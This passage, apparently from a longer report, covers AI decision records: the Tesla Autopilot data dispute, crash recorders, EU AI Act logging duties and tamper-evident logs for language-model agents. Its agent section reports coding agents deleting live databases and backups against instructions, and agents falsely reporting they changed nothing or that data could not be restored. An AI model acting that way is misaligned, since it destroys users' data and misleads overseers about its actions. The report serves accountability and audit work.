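Tesla admitted that the snapshot had been on its servers since the crash. It said it had searched its index for the ID numbers of the computer and the trip, found neither, and concluded that the car had never sent the file. According to Thadani and Siddiqui, testimony from an Autopilot engineer suggested that somebody at Tesla had probably deleted the server copy deliberately. Law360 reports that the Autopilot team's manager told the jury the data had probably been deleted or moved by accident, but that he could not explain how.

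The car's own copy survived because a file marked for deletion stays in storage until something overwrites it. Tesla proposed switching on the Autopilot computer to see what it contained, but this could have overwritten the file, since starting it up also starts automatic processes that may include software updates. A hacker advising the plaintiffs, known online as greentheonly, objected strongly. He worked instead from an exact copy of the computer's storage and found the key data within minutes.

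### What the snapshot showed

The video he made from the snapshot shows the car detecting a vehicle about 170 feet away and a pedestrian about 116 feet away. At 62 mph a car covers 91 feet a second, so these detections came roughly 1.9 and 1.3 seconds before the collision. The car also planned a path straight through the parked Chevrolet. The plaintiffs said that log data Tesla had been slow to hand over would show the radar detecting the Chevrolet from over 350 feet, or nearly 4 seconds, away.

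Both sides welcomed the evidence. Tesla's lawyer told the jury it was "amazingly helpful" because it proved that an attentive driver would have had time to react. The plaintiffs' lawyer argued that the car had failed to warn McGee that the road was ending. The snapshot can support both claims because the two sides disagreed about how the car should have responded to what it detected.

McGee had also been pressing the accelerator. In a motion after the trial, Tesla (2025) said that the car had alerted him five times in the last 75 seconds, and that one message warned him that cruise control would not brake while his foot was on the pedal. Tesla argued that cars of that generation were not built to stop for objects outside their lane. To test whether the car would have stopped if McGee had lifted his foot, an investigator could run the 2019 software on the recorded data with the accelerator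 released, provided somebody has kept the software and the data.

In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and ordered it to pay $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026. Tesla appealed, and on 9 July the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to cancel the award or limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to 快科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡* (2026), a Chinese news report. That limit would reduce the punitive damages to about $130 million.

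It is hard to know how much the missing snapshot influenced the jury. Judge Bloom ruled that Tesla's handling of the data was irrelevant to punitive damages, but let the plaintiffs argue that it suggested Tesla knew Autopilot was defective. Tesla complains that three witnesses testified only about its handling of the data, and quotes the plaintiffs' main expert as saying that the jury imposed punitive damages because of a cover-up. The two outside experts in Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla’s Liability in Crash Case* (2025) instead pointed to Tesla's marketing, its weak monitoring of drivers, and its failure to stop people from using Autopilot on unsuitable roads.

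### How courts treat missing records

In *Schmidt v. Shifflett* (2019), a missing-phone dispute from another road crash, the court defined spoliation as destroying or significantly altering evidence, or failing to preserve it for use in a lawsuit. US federal courts deal with electronic records mainly under Rule 37 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which treats withheld data and lost data differently.

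If a party disobeys an order to hand over records, the court can treat disputed facts as proved, exclude that party's evidence, or enter a default judgment, deciding the case against it without a trial. The plaintiffs in Key Largo asked for a default judgment, or at least a ruling that Autopilot was defective. Courts usually impose such severe penalties only if the party acted wilfully or in bad faith, the other side suffered harm, and a milder penalty would not be enough.

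Judge Bloom found too little evidence that Tesla meant to hide the data, and noted that the plaintiffs had it three months before the trial. She called Tesla's failure negligent and ordered the company to pay the costs of recovering and testing the snapshot, including lawyers' and experts' fees.

Another part of the rule applies when electronic data is lost and nobody can restore or replace it. A court may then tell the jury to assume the data was unfavourable to the party that lost it, but only if the court finds that this party intended to deprive the other side of the data. Some courts used to give this instruction when a party had merely been careless. The rule's drafters wanted to end that practice, as the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2016) noted in a dispute over a company's discarded emails.

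This weakens one remedy that Doshi-Velez and colleagues suggested, having courts draw inferences against whoever should have kept the information. If the car's copy had also been overwritten, the plaintiffs would have had to prove intent to rely on that inference, and on the evidence in the April 2025 order, they would probably have failed.

Courts can be much harsher when they do find intent. In a trade-secrets case between two self-driving companies, AllRide left an auto-delete setting running on its email server after WeRide sued, and the judge entered a default against AllRide, according to Orrick's *Spoliation by Self-Driving Startup Leads to Terminating Sanctions* (2020). CleanTechnica (2025) reports that in October 2025, a Florida state judge in a separate suit found that Tesla had deliberately disregarded orders to produce test records. Tesla had handed over 123,000 pages only that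 July. According to Electrek, the judge called Tesla's claim that it could not find the records "not credible".

These penalties apply only to records that once existed. A company doesn't commit spoliation by building a car that never records how it classified a pedestrian, so separate rules have to specify what a car must record.

### What cars must record

The oldest such device is the event data recorder, which helps investigators find out how severe a crash was and what the driver did. The European Union has required one in every new car since July 2024. The United States doesn't require one, but nearly all new cars there have one, and it must store data including speed, accelerator position, whether the brake was on, seat-belt use and airbag timing. The recorder saves this data if the car's speed changes by about 5 mph within 0.15 seconds, or if an airbag goes off.

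American rules have required 5 seconds of data from before a crash, at two readings a second. In December 2024 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration raised this to 20 seconds at ten readings a second. The change as issued gives most manufacturers until September 2027 to comply.

Even the basic fields can settle an important question, such as whether the driver overrode the automated system. After a Tesla hit a house in Texas and killed a 76-year-old woman, the NTSB found that the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down and overridden Autopilot, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*.

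UN Regulation 157 requires a second device, the data storage system for automated driving, whose main purpose is to establish whether the driver or the system was in control. The regulation covers systems that keep a car in its lane without the driver's constant attention. The device must make an entry whenever:

- the system is switched on or off, including how the driver switched it off;
- the system asks the driver to take over, and why;
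- the system reduces or ignores the driver's input;
- an emergency manoeuvre starts or ends;
- the system starts a controlled stop because the driver has not responded;
- the car detects a collision, or the event data recorder is triggered;
- the system or the car has a severe failure.

Later amendments added entries for lane changes. Each entry has a date and a time to the nearest second, and investigators must be able to tell which software version was running. A note in the regulation suggests a capacity of 2,500 entries, or about six months of use. When the memory is full, new entries replace the oldest.

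### Whether these fields would have explained Tempe

An event data recorder might not have saved anything in Tempe. The SUV weighed far more than the woman and her bicycle, so hitting her barely slowed it. Its speed fell from 39 mph just before impact to 37 mph when the operator braked 0.7 seconds later, and no airbag went off. (Volvo's own modules did store between 8 and 15 seconds of data, and their readings matched Uber's log.)

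Even if a recorder had saved the data, investigators could have misread it. The data would have shown the car slowing from about 45 to 39 mph before the impact, as though it were reacting to the woman. Uber's log shows that the car began slowing because its route included a right turn at the next junction.

Regulation 157 would not have applied, because it covers only roads where pedestrians and cyclists are banned. If Uber's car had carried the device, investigators would have found entries for the system being switched on 19 minutes before the crash, the operator overriding it with the steering wheel, and a collision. The times would have been recorded to the nearest second, so investigators could not have known that she had taken over only 0.02 seconds before impact. The entries might have suggested that she was the one driving.

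Neither device stores how the software classified an object, what path it predicted or why it held back from braking, so neither would have revealed the fault. These records can be small. If a car tracks 100 objects, updates each one ten times a second and uses 50 bytes per update, 20 seconds takes 1 megabyte. Rerunning the decision would also require the software and the sensor data, which takes far more space. A car that uses a single network to turn camera images into steering might have no classes to record, unless its designers had trained the network to produce them.

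China's mandatory standard GB 44497-2024, which took effect in January 2026, goes further than Regulation 157 by covering data about a car's surroundings as well as the state of its system. Such data would help explain a crash like the one in Tempe if it includes the classes the software assigned to objects and the paths it predicted for them, because pictures of the road would show the woman but not that the software had discarded her earlier positions.

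Access to the records matters as much as their content. American rules require manufacturers to ensure that anyone can buy a tool to read an event data recorder. The Tesla snapshot was not part of that standard data, so the plaintiffs had to rely on Tesla until they found an expert who could extract it without the company's help. He told Thadani and Siddiqui that Tesla has since tightened its controls and he could not extract the data if the same crash happened today.

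## The EU AI Act: logging as a legal duty

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires certain AI systems to be able to log events automatically. Vehicle rules name the data that a car must record, but the Act covers too many kinds of AI system to name the data for each. It leaves most of the choice of events to the companies that build the systems.

The duty applies to systems the Act classes as high-risk. Some are parts of regulated products, such as medical devices. Others serve purposes listed in the Act's Annex III, which include employment, education, essential services and law enforcement, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Artificial Intelligence Act*. The Act divides responsibilities between the *provider*, which develops the system and puts it on the market, and the *deployer*, which uses it. If an employer buys recruitment software, the software company is the provider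 and the employer is the deployer.

### What the logs are for

High-risk systems must technically allow the automatic recording of events over their lifetime, according to the European Commission's *Article 12*, an online copy of the legal text. The logs have to record events that are relevant for:

- identifying situations in which the system may endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights, or in which somebody has substantially modified it;
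- helping the provider monitor the system once it is on the market;
- helping the deployer monitor the system in operation.

These purposes do not include explaining a decision to the person it affected. A log kept for these purposes may well help with an explanation, but a provider can design the log without considering that use.

Article 12 sets minimum log contents for only one kind of system, remote biometric identification, which recognises people at a distance. An example is software that compares faces in a street with a police watchlist. The logs of these systems must record the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result.

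Someone the police stopped by mistake could use such a log to find out which image triggered the match and who confirmed it. The legal minimum doesn't include the similarity score, the threshold for a match or the software version, so the log might not show how close the match was. The minimum also leaves out faces that matched nobody, so the police don't have to store the face of everyone who walked past, but an auditor can't use a log that meets only the minimum to count the wanted people the system missed.

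Providers and deployers must each keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. If the recruitment software runs on the provider's servers, the employer may have no logs to keep. The provider's duty is in *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the text, and the deployer's is in the European Commission's *Article 26*.

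### What an explanation must contain

The Act also gives people a right to an explanation (European Commission, *Article 86*). The right covers decisions that a deployer bases on the output of an Annex III system, except systems for critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then give them "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

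"Main elements" comes close to the Harvard group's first question, about the main factors. Article 86 does not mention the other two, whether a change would have altered the decision and why similar cases came out differently. It also applies only where no other EU law already provides the right. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) provides such a right for significant decisions made solely by automated means, and AlgoSoc argues that Article 86 may therefore have limited practical effect.

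The EU Court of Justice interpreted the GDPR right in February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month after an automated check by Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor credit risk. She asked for an explanation of the decision, and Dun & Bradstreet resisted, arguing in part that its method was a trade secret.

According to BEUC's *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), the Court ruled that the company had to explain the procedure and principles it had actually applied to her data, in a "concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible form". A formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because she could not be expected to follow either. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result.

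Such an explanation answers the Harvard group's second question and is the kind that Wachter and colleagues proposed in 2017. To give it, a company must still have her data and the version of the model that rated her. The GDPR therefore gives companies a practical reason to keep decision records, although the judgment is about explanations and sets no rule on logging.

The Court held that a company claiming trade secrecy must give the disputed information to the data-protection authority or a court, which weighs the applicant's interest in access against the company's interest in secrecy and decides how much the applicant receives. The company can't withhold information merely by calling it secret, and national law can't exclude access in every case involving a trade secret. But the applicant has no automatic right to see the secret. This procedure depends on an authority with enough technical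 skill to judge what the material reveals.

BEUC, a federation of European consumer organisations, argues that the same standard should govern Article 86, because both laws use the word "meaningful". It wants explanations that let people recognise a breach of their rights and complain about it. The argument from wording is reasonable, but Article 86 also covers decisions that a person made with a system's help. Rerunning the system on a different CV shows what score it would have given, but not what the recruiter would have done with that score.

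### When the duties apply

The logging duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. Days before, the EU postponed them through an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026). The regulation attributes the postponement to the late delivery of technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities.

| Date | What starts to apply |
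|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | Most of the Act, including Article 86 on paper |
| 2 December 2027 | Logging and retention for Annex III systems |
| 2 August 2028 | Logging and retention for high-risk systems in regulated products |
| 2 August 2030 | Duties for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

In December 2026, no company yet has to comply with Articles 12, 19 or 26. The start date of Article 86, the right to an explanation, is less certain. Article 86 is in a different chapter from the postponed rules, and the Omnibus did not change the general start date, as FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) notes. *Enlightenment 4.0* (2025), a manual from Austria's social affairs ministry (Sozialministerium), had given 2 August 2026 as the date for this right, and nothing in the Omnibus expressly changes it.

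Even so, the right in Article 86 may be of no use to anyone before December 2027, because it applies to high-risk systems and the rules that classify a system as high-risk are among those postponed. The Act also exempts companies whose high-risk systems were on the market before the new date, unless the design later changes significantly. One could argue that the right applies sooner, since Article 86 identifies its systems by pointing to Annex III and lawmakers could have delayed it explicitly. But the exemption makes a delay the more convincing reading, because it covers the whole Act and not just the logging chapter.

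The same exemption could weaken logging for years. It covers every unit of a type and model if the provider lawfully sold at least one before the deadline. A company that launches recruitment software in November 2027 could keep selling it to private employers without the required logs until its design changes significantly. Most software changes often, so how long the exemption lasts depends largely on whether retraining a model on new data counts as such a change.

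### What the draft standards add

The phrase "events relevant for" monitoring is too vague to program, so standards bodies are writing the details. A provider that follows a harmonised standard, meaning a European standard that the EU has formally adopted for the Act, is presumed to comply with the law.

The draft international standard ISO/IEC 24970 covers the technical side of logging, and the draft European standard prEN 18229-1 fits logging to the AI Act. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) attributes this division to a 1991 agreement under which the European standards bodies avoid duplicating international work.

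CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the May 2026 draft of the European standard, defines an event as a change of state or circumstances over time. A new sensor reading, a drop in accuracy or a change in security status would count. An expected change that doesn't happen would also count, such as a review that a recruiter was supposed to do but didn't.

Nobody can log every such change, so the provider has to choose. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a draft of the international standard, bases this choice on risk. The provider considers what could go wrong, then decides which events the system should detect, which of those are relevant, and which relevant events to log. The technical documentation must explain and justify the criteria.

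The usefulness of a log designed this way depends on the quality of the risk assessment. If nobody foresaw that the software would misread foreign qualifications, the log may have no entry for it. According to the introduction to the international draft, developers can't fully know what is important to log until the system is running. The European draft provides for continual reassessment, which improves the record of later decisions but can't supply information that wasn't recorded about earlier ones.

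In the international draft, a log entry can include a timestamp, a label for the component or person that produced it, a code for the type of event, a severity level and the data itself, such as input features, output values or error traces. The draft also mentions logs that people can understand without complex tools, which concerns how the log is presented. A reader could easily open a neatly formatted list of 4,096 activations and still not understand what the numbers mean.

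The European draft defines traceability as the ability to reconstruct from the logs a "sufficient account" of how the system was functioning. The account is sufficient if an authority or the provider can verify that the system matched the version put on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. A recruitment system could pass that test for every application even if no one could explain to applicants why it had scored them badly.

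The European draft goes further than the Act's six-month retention requirement. If a foreseeable harm is irreversible, the provider must arrange for logs to last until somebody can identify and attribute the harm.

Neither logging standard was final in June 2026. Smith reported that month that the international standard had reached its final draft and the European one had gone out for comment. As updated in October 2026, the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025) lists only one published harmonised standard for high-risk systems, which covers quality management. The catalogue entries for the two logging drafts give publication dates in May and June 2027, about six months before the first logging duties begin. The standards bodies missed deadlines for the whole set in April and August 2025.

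### A rejected job applicant

Suppose a provider launches a recruitment system in January 2028. The system reads applications and scores them out of 100, and an employer's recruiters normally reject anyone below 65. The provider assesses the risks and identifies two dangers, unreadable files and unfair scores. It decides to log every score, file error, recruiter decision and model change.

The employer has to tell applicants that it uses the system. On 3 March an application scores 59, and the system logs this entry:

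| Part of the entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Time | 3 March 2028, 10:14:07 |
| Source | Scoring model, version 3.2 |
| Event | Output produced |
| Data | Application 4471, score 59, pass mark 65 |
| Severity | Normal |

A second entry records that a recruiter confirmed the rejection at 10:14:19. In May the applicant asks for an explanation.

| Question | Do the two entries answer it? | What else the employer would need |
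|---|---|---|
| Did the system score the application, and with which version? | Yes | Nothing |
| Did a person review the score? | Partly | Evidence of what the recruiter looked at |
| Does the same application still get 59? | No | The application and the stored model |
| What were the main factors? | No | Those two, and terms for the factors |
| Would a shorter career gap have changed the score? | No | Those two, and a way to change only the gap |
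| Why did a similar applicant pass? | No | Both applications, the model and the terms |
| Does the system score one ethnic group lower? | No | Many applications, and applicants' ethnic origin |

The entries do help with the second question. Twelve seconds is very little time to read an application, which suggests that the recruiter simply accepted the score. This could help the applicant argue that the decision was effectively automated, which would bring it under the GDPR right that the Court interpreted in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*.

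Now suppose the provider goes beyond its legal duty and stores every application and every version of the model. The employer can rerun the decision and get 59 again. Because a CV is text, the employer can also edit it and rescore it to learn, to some extent, what affected the result. Changing the dates to close a two-year gap, for example, might raise the score to 68. But the employer has to guess that the gap is worth testing, and if the system had scored a recorded interview, there would be no line of text to edit.

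A provider could instead have trained the model on listed terms, as Koh and colleagues did with knee X-rays. Say it rates each application from 0 to 1 on three terms and computes

score = 40 × skills + 30 × experience + 30 × continuity of employment

This applicant gets 0.8, 0.7 and 0.2, so the score is 32 + 21 + 6 = 59. If continuity had been 0.5, the last part would have been 15 and the score 68, above the pass mark. With those three numbers in the log's data field, the employer can name the career gap as the largest loss relative to the maximum and say what would have changed the result. An applicant who took the two years off to care for a child would then know what to challenge. (The employer would also need to check the terms for leakage.)

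Article 12 does not require the provider to build the system this way. Article 13 comes closest, by requiring a high-risk system to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output. The system's instructions must also cover, where applicable, its capacity to provide information relevant to explaining that output. An employer could cite these requirements to argue for interpretable terms. But a provider could probably comply by including a guide to what scores in the fifties usually mean, and "where applicable" allows for a system with no such capacity. American credit law instead requires specific reasons, and a lender has to arrange its model and records so that it can give them.

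The AI Act also requires the employer to give the applicant an explanation, although the provider has more power to produce one. The provider chose the model, the terms and the events, and may hold the only copy of version 3.2. The amended Act requires a provider and its own suppliers to agree in writing on technical access, but an employer has to negotiate its own access before it signs the contract.

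The Omnibus improved the law on the last question in the table by adding Article 4a, which comes close to what the Harvard group wanted for sensitive data. Providers of high-risk systems may process data such as ethnic origin if detecting and correcting bias strictly requires it and other data, including synthetic data, won't do. Deployers may now do so too, although the permission doesn't oblige them to check for bias. They must restrict access to the data, not pass it on, and delete it once they have corrected the bias or the data's retention period has ended.

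### Keeping records and deleting them

That last condition protects the applicants, but an auditor who doubts the result two years later can't repeat the test. Decision records in general raise the same conflict between privacy and later review, because a record complete enough to replay a rejection contains the application itself. Under the GDPR, a company may collect only the personal data it needs for its purpose, and must not keep it in identifiable form for longer than that purpose requires.

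The AI Act does not override these limits. The six-month minimum applies unless other law, "in particular" data-protection law, provides otherwise. The Omnibus confirms that the GDPR still governs personal data in AI systems, with narrow exceptions. Other law can therefore shorten the six-month period, and the minimum does not itself permit keeping everything for that long.

The case for longer storage is that people often discover harm late. A pattern of discrimination, for example, may become visible only when many rejected applicants compare their experiences. Regulators also work slowly. For the systems that the EU's AI Office supervises directly, such as those a company builds on its own general-purpose model, the Omnibus gives the office five years to act on an infringement, ten times the minimum time logs must be kept. The office can order a company to preserve data, but the company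 may have already deleted it.

Deletion can also protect applicants. A rejected applicant usually gains little from having their CV, health details and family circumstances on the employer's servers. The file could leak, or the company could use it to train the next model. Logs also collect information about staff. The entry that exposed a 12-second review would let a manager time every recruiter all day. The people the record is supposed to protect bear most of the risk of storing it, usually without having asked for the record to be kept.

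The conflict is more serious for some parts of the record than for others. A provider can usually keep old versions of a model for years with little risk to applicants' privacy, unless the model has memorised personal data. Three term values reveal far less than a CV and are still enough to answer the what-if question about the career gap, which is another advantage of building the terms in. However, somebody would still need the original CV to check whether the system misread it.

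Removing names from the logs, which both drafts cover under "de-identification", works well for audits of many decisions at once, but an employer that can't link an entry to an applicant can't explain that applicant's rejection under Article 86. One compromise is to replace names with codes and have a separate body hold the key. The GDPR still treats such data as personal, so the storage limits apply, but a leak does less damage.

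An employer could also give each rejected applicant a digitally signed copy of their record, then delete the original when the retention period ends. The signature would prove that nobody had altered the copy, and the applicant would decide how long to keep it. The provider would still have to keep the model for anyone to probe the decision, and an auditor looking for discrimination would have to persuade many applicants to share their copies.

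Whatever retention period a company chooses, it needs a way to stop deletion when a dispute begins. The GDPR lets a company refuse to erase data it needs for a legal claim, so an employer that receives a complaint in May can preserve the March log entries, the application and version 3.2 of the model together. If the employer deletes them on separate schedules, it may keep the log but lose the model the log refers to.

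## Language-model agents: recording and replaying a chain of actions

A language-model agent makes a series of decisions, whereas a recruitment system that scores applications makes one per applicant. The agent's model reads a text containing its instructions and everything that has happened so far, then writes a request to use a tool, such as a search engine, a database or an email account. Ordinary software carries out the request and adds the result to the text, which the model rereads before choosing the next step. A task can take hundreds of steps, and a mistake in one may cause harm much later.

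### A wiped database

In 2026 a coding agent erased the live customer database of Wisp, a company that sells blogging software. Wisp's *How to Forensically Investigate a Database Wipe* describes how the staff worked out what had happened.

The staff found no explanation in the application's logs or recent code changes, so they examined the database. Every table looked newly created, which meant that something had destroyed and rebuilt the tables, not just deleted their rows. Only tables managed by the tool Prisma were affected, which suggested that a Prisma command was the cause. The agent, Anthropic's Claude Code, saves a transcript of each session on the developer's computer. The staff searched nearly 2,000 of these files for dangerous Prisma commands and found one session from the time when the tables were rebuilt.

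In that session the agent first wrote "Read-only checks only: no edits, no writes." At 14:32:39 it ran a command that compares a database's structure with the structure its developers planned. It then reported that the live database was "completely healthy" and that it had changed nothing. But the command needs a scratch database, and Prisma explains that the tool wipes it without asking at the start of every run. The agent had entered the live database's address as the scratch database, so the command wiped the live data. The first new customer account in the empty database dates from 14:33:51, 72 seconds after the agent ran the command.

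The transcript therefore established what the agent did, when, and what it wrote about it. Wisp also thinks it proves that the agent believed the command was safe. That is a reasonable guess, but the agent's words can't prove it, and they don't explain why it entered the live address. The agent may not have known that the tool wipes scratch databases, or it may have mixed up two addresses. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676*, another developer lost all 22 tables of a live database on 28 July 2026 when an agent using Claude Opus 5 ran the same command. Models may therefore be prone to this mistake, and rerunning the session could help find out why.

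Asking an agent afterwards what it did is a poor substitute for a transcript. In July 2025, an agent made by Replit deleted a user's database and told him that he could not restore the data, but he restored it himself (Fortune, 2025).

One company's records may also cover only part of the chain. In April 2026 an agent deleted the database and backups of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental firms, with a single request to its hosting company, Railway. The request took nine seconds and the outage lasted 30 hours, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. Railway later recovered the data. Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, writes for Railway that the request was properly authenticated and that Railway's system treated it like a request from any automated script. He says the agent had decided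 that deletion was a reasonable step towards fixing something unrelated. The request doesn't include this reasoning, so an investigator would need the agent's session to check it. The investigator would also need the agent's instructions, since these prohibited destructive commands unless somebody explicitly asked for one, according to Chandler (2026) in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*.

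### What a usable record contains

These cases suggest what to store for each step:

- the instructions in force, including standing ones from the company as well as the user's request;
- any text the agent retrieved, as it stood at the time;
- the version of the model and its settings;
- each tool call with its exact parameters, and the result that came back;
- any approval, with the person's identity and what they saw when they approved;
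- links from each step to the earlier steps that led to it.

Before today's agents existed, *A Berkeley View of Systems Challenges for AI* (Stoica, Song and colleagues, 2017) called for AI systems that trace changes in outcomes back to the data sources that caused them. People who work on agents now broadly agree that agents should be auditable, but they disagree about which records to keep.

In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), Carson Ezell, Xavier Roberts-Gaal and Alan Chan divide the causes of an incident into three groups: the system itself, such as its training data; its circumstances, such as a malicious instruction hidden in a web page; and errors in the agent's reasoning, such as misunderstanding a request. So that investigators can tell these causes apart, they want developers and deployers to keep activity logs, system documentation and information about the system's tools,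 and to give investigators access on request. They point out that public incident reports usually leave out the most useful material, such as the agent's written reasoning, because it is sensitive.

OpenTelemetry, a widely used open standard for recording what software does, is designed around what engineers need to fix faults. Its conventions for language models include fields for the model, its temperature (a setting for randomness) and each tool call, and an identifier links each step to its parent. Under these conventions, instructions and messages should not be stored by default, because they can be long and private. Unless the operator turns on storage for them, an investigator can see an outline of the steps but not the text the model was responding to.

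Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, designed a format for disputes. Each entry has eight fields:

- the action the model proposed;
- the automatic rules that checked it;
- any human approval;
- what actually ran;
- what changed as a result;
- the sources the agent had read, and whether it was working on a live or a test system;
- the versions of the agent's software;
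- any other agent that had delegated the task.

The last field could connect one company's log to another's, which would help in a case like PocketOS.

The format is better suited to reconstruction than to probing. None of its eight fields is for the language model's version, settings or full instructions. For retrieved sources, the recorder keeps a short fingerprint of the content, which can verify a surviving copy but can't restore a lost page.

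The code for a design can also record less than the design calls for. Yu (2026), in *From Goals to Aspects, Revisited*, proposes an audit trail that stores each tool call with its parameters, the request that triggered it and the agent's chain of reasoning. In the sample code, the entry made before each action contains only the time, the session, the name of the function and the stage. A similar entry for Wisp would have shown that the agent ran a command, but not the address that made the command destructive.

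### One refund decision as a record

Suppose an online shop uses an agent to answer refund requests. On 4 May a customer asks for a refund on a broken coffee machine, and the agent refuses. The shop has this record:

| Step | Event | Content | Follows from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Instructions loaded | Apply shop policy; staff must approve refunds over $100; model version 5.1, temperature 0.7 | |
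| 2 | Customer's message | The machine has stopped working; wants $140 back | |
| 3 | Tool call: find order | Bought on 25 March for $140 | 2 |
| 4 | Tool call: search help pages for "return period" | "Returns" page: 30 days for unwanted items | 1, 2 |
| 5 | Proposed action | Refuse: outside the return period | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| 6 | Approval check | Refusals need no approval | 1, 5 |
| 7 | Tool call: send email | Refusal sent | 6 |

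The order was 40 days old, so the refusal fits the page that the agent found. But that page is about unwanted items, and the agent never opened the shop's other page, which allows a year for faulty ones. If the shop had logged only steps 5 and 7, an investigator might have thought that the model had misapplied the policy, when it had never received the relevant part. Step 6 also shows that staff check large refunds but not refusals, so nobody was in a position to catch this mistake.

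The links in the last column list what could have influenced a decision. By step 5, the model had the content of steps 1 to 4 in its context, so the investigator still has to find out what actually influenced its decision.

### Making alterations visible

The shop has a reason to tamper with this record. If the customer sues, an employee could add the page on faulty goods to step 4 to make the mistake look like a one-off error by the model. Wisp calls its transcript immutable, but it was an ordinary file on a developer's computer that anyone with access to the computer could have edited.

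A *hash chain* makes such changes visible. A hash function H turns any data into a short fingerprint, in such a way that nobody can feasibly find different data with the same fingerprint. Write eᵢ for entry i and ‖ for joining two pieces of data. The fingerprint of each entry also covers the fingerprint before it:

hᵢ = H(eᵢ ‖ hᵢ₋₁)

A toy version shows the effect. Let each entry be a number, and let each fingerprint be the entry plus 7 times the previous fingerprint, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 101. Starting from 0, the entries 12, 30 and 45 give:

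- h₁ = 12
- h₂ = 30 + 7 × 12 = 114, which leaves 13
- h₃ = 45 + 7 × 13 = 136, which leaves 35

If somebody changes the second entry from 30 to 31, h₂ becomes 14 and h₃ becomes 42. Anyone who noted the final 35 can tell that something earlier has changed. (A real hash function such as SHA-256 has about 10⁷⁷ possible fingerprints, compared with 101 here.)

An employee who controls the whole log can change the second entry, recalculate every later fingerprint and present a consistent chain. Detecting the change therefore requires someone outside the shop to hold a copy of a recent fingerprint, such as the noted 35.

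Bindschaedler and colleagues do this in batches. After every 100 entries or so, their software combines the entries' fingerprints in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, until only one fingerprint M is left. It links this to the previous batch,

Rₜ = H(Mₜ ‖ Rₜ₋₁)

and publishes Rₜ, which is 32 bytes long, on a public blockchain. The customer's lawyer can then check one disclosed entry against the published value without trusting the shop and without seeing the other 99 entries.

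This arrangement also eases the conflict between keeping records and deleting personal data. The chain is built from fingerprints, and the content sits in a separate encrypted store, so the shop can destroy the keys to a customer's data without breaking the chain. Bindschaedler and colleagues don't claim that this satisfies the GDPR in every case.

### Entries that were false or missing from the start

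A hash chain can show that nobody has changed an entry since its fingerprint left the company, but not that the entry was true. Wisp's agent falsely wrote that it had changed nothing, and a hash chain would have preserved that statement. It would also preserve "approved by a manager" if the shop's software wrote that when no manager had looked.

The chain also can't reveal an action that never reached the recorder. If the agent had also opened the page on faulty goods through a browser that wasn't connected to the log, the entries would still run from 1 to 7 with matching fingerprints. Bindschaedler and colleagues state that completeness was not a goal of their system. It can detect a missing batch, but not an event that was never recorded in its batch. If an intruder takes over the computer, entries written after that can't be trusted.

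Some partial remedies exist. Approvers can sign with a personal cryptographic key, so that the shop's software can't forge an approval. Special hardware can confirm that the program passing on the agent's tool calls is unmodified, which makes the log harder to bypass, though Bindschaedler and colleagues leave this for future work. The simplest check is a second source that the first can't influence. In Wisp's case, the time of the first new account was such a source, and a shop could compare its log with its bank's record of refunds.

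### Costs and test results

Bindschaedler and colleagues measured their recorder on a stream of 10,000 invented agent actions.

| | Plain log | Full recorder |
|---|---|---|
| Typical (median) time per entry | 20 microseconds | 48 microseconds |
| Slowest 1% of entries | over 0.03 milliseconds | over 30 milliseconds |
| Storage per entry | 272 bytes | 512 bytes |

The recorder adds about 27 microseconds and 240 bytes compared with a plain log. The 48 microseconds and 512 bytes that the paper's summary describes as additions are totals. The slow entries are those that close a batch, because the software then also has to sign a transaction. This overhead matters little for an agent that waits for a language model at every step.

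At the prices the researchers assumed, publishing the fingerprints of 100,000 entries in batches of 100 would cost about $2.30 on a low-cost network built on the Ethereum blockchain, or $6,885 on Ethereum itself. Smaller batches cost more but leave less time for someone to alter entries before publication.

They then tampered with the log at ten positions, including the last two entries, and counted how often their software noticed.

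| Tampering | Plain log | Hash chain | Chain and batches | Batches also published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editing an entry | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Deleting an entry | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Swapping entries | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Presenting a second version of events | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The chain alone missed changes to the last entry, because no later entry contained its fingerprint. A second version of events is a complete, internally consistent log, so only a fingerprint published earlier can show which log came first. There were no false alarms. These results are close to what the mathematics guarantees, so they mainly confirm that the program works as designed.

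The search tests are more useful to an investigator. In an invented attack, the researchers looked for the log entry that showed a safety rule checking a destructive command. A text search of the plain log returned 79 entries, only one of them correct, while a search of the labelled fields returned only the correct entry. The advantage would probably be smaller in practice, because the researchers wrote both the failures and the questions, and companies often have better tools than a text search.

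### Why the same prompt can give different answers

A record can show what the agent did without anyone running the model again. Checking the record by replay is harder, because language models often give different outputs for the same input.

Part of this is deliberate. Software turns the model's score s for each possible next token into a probability, using the temperature T:

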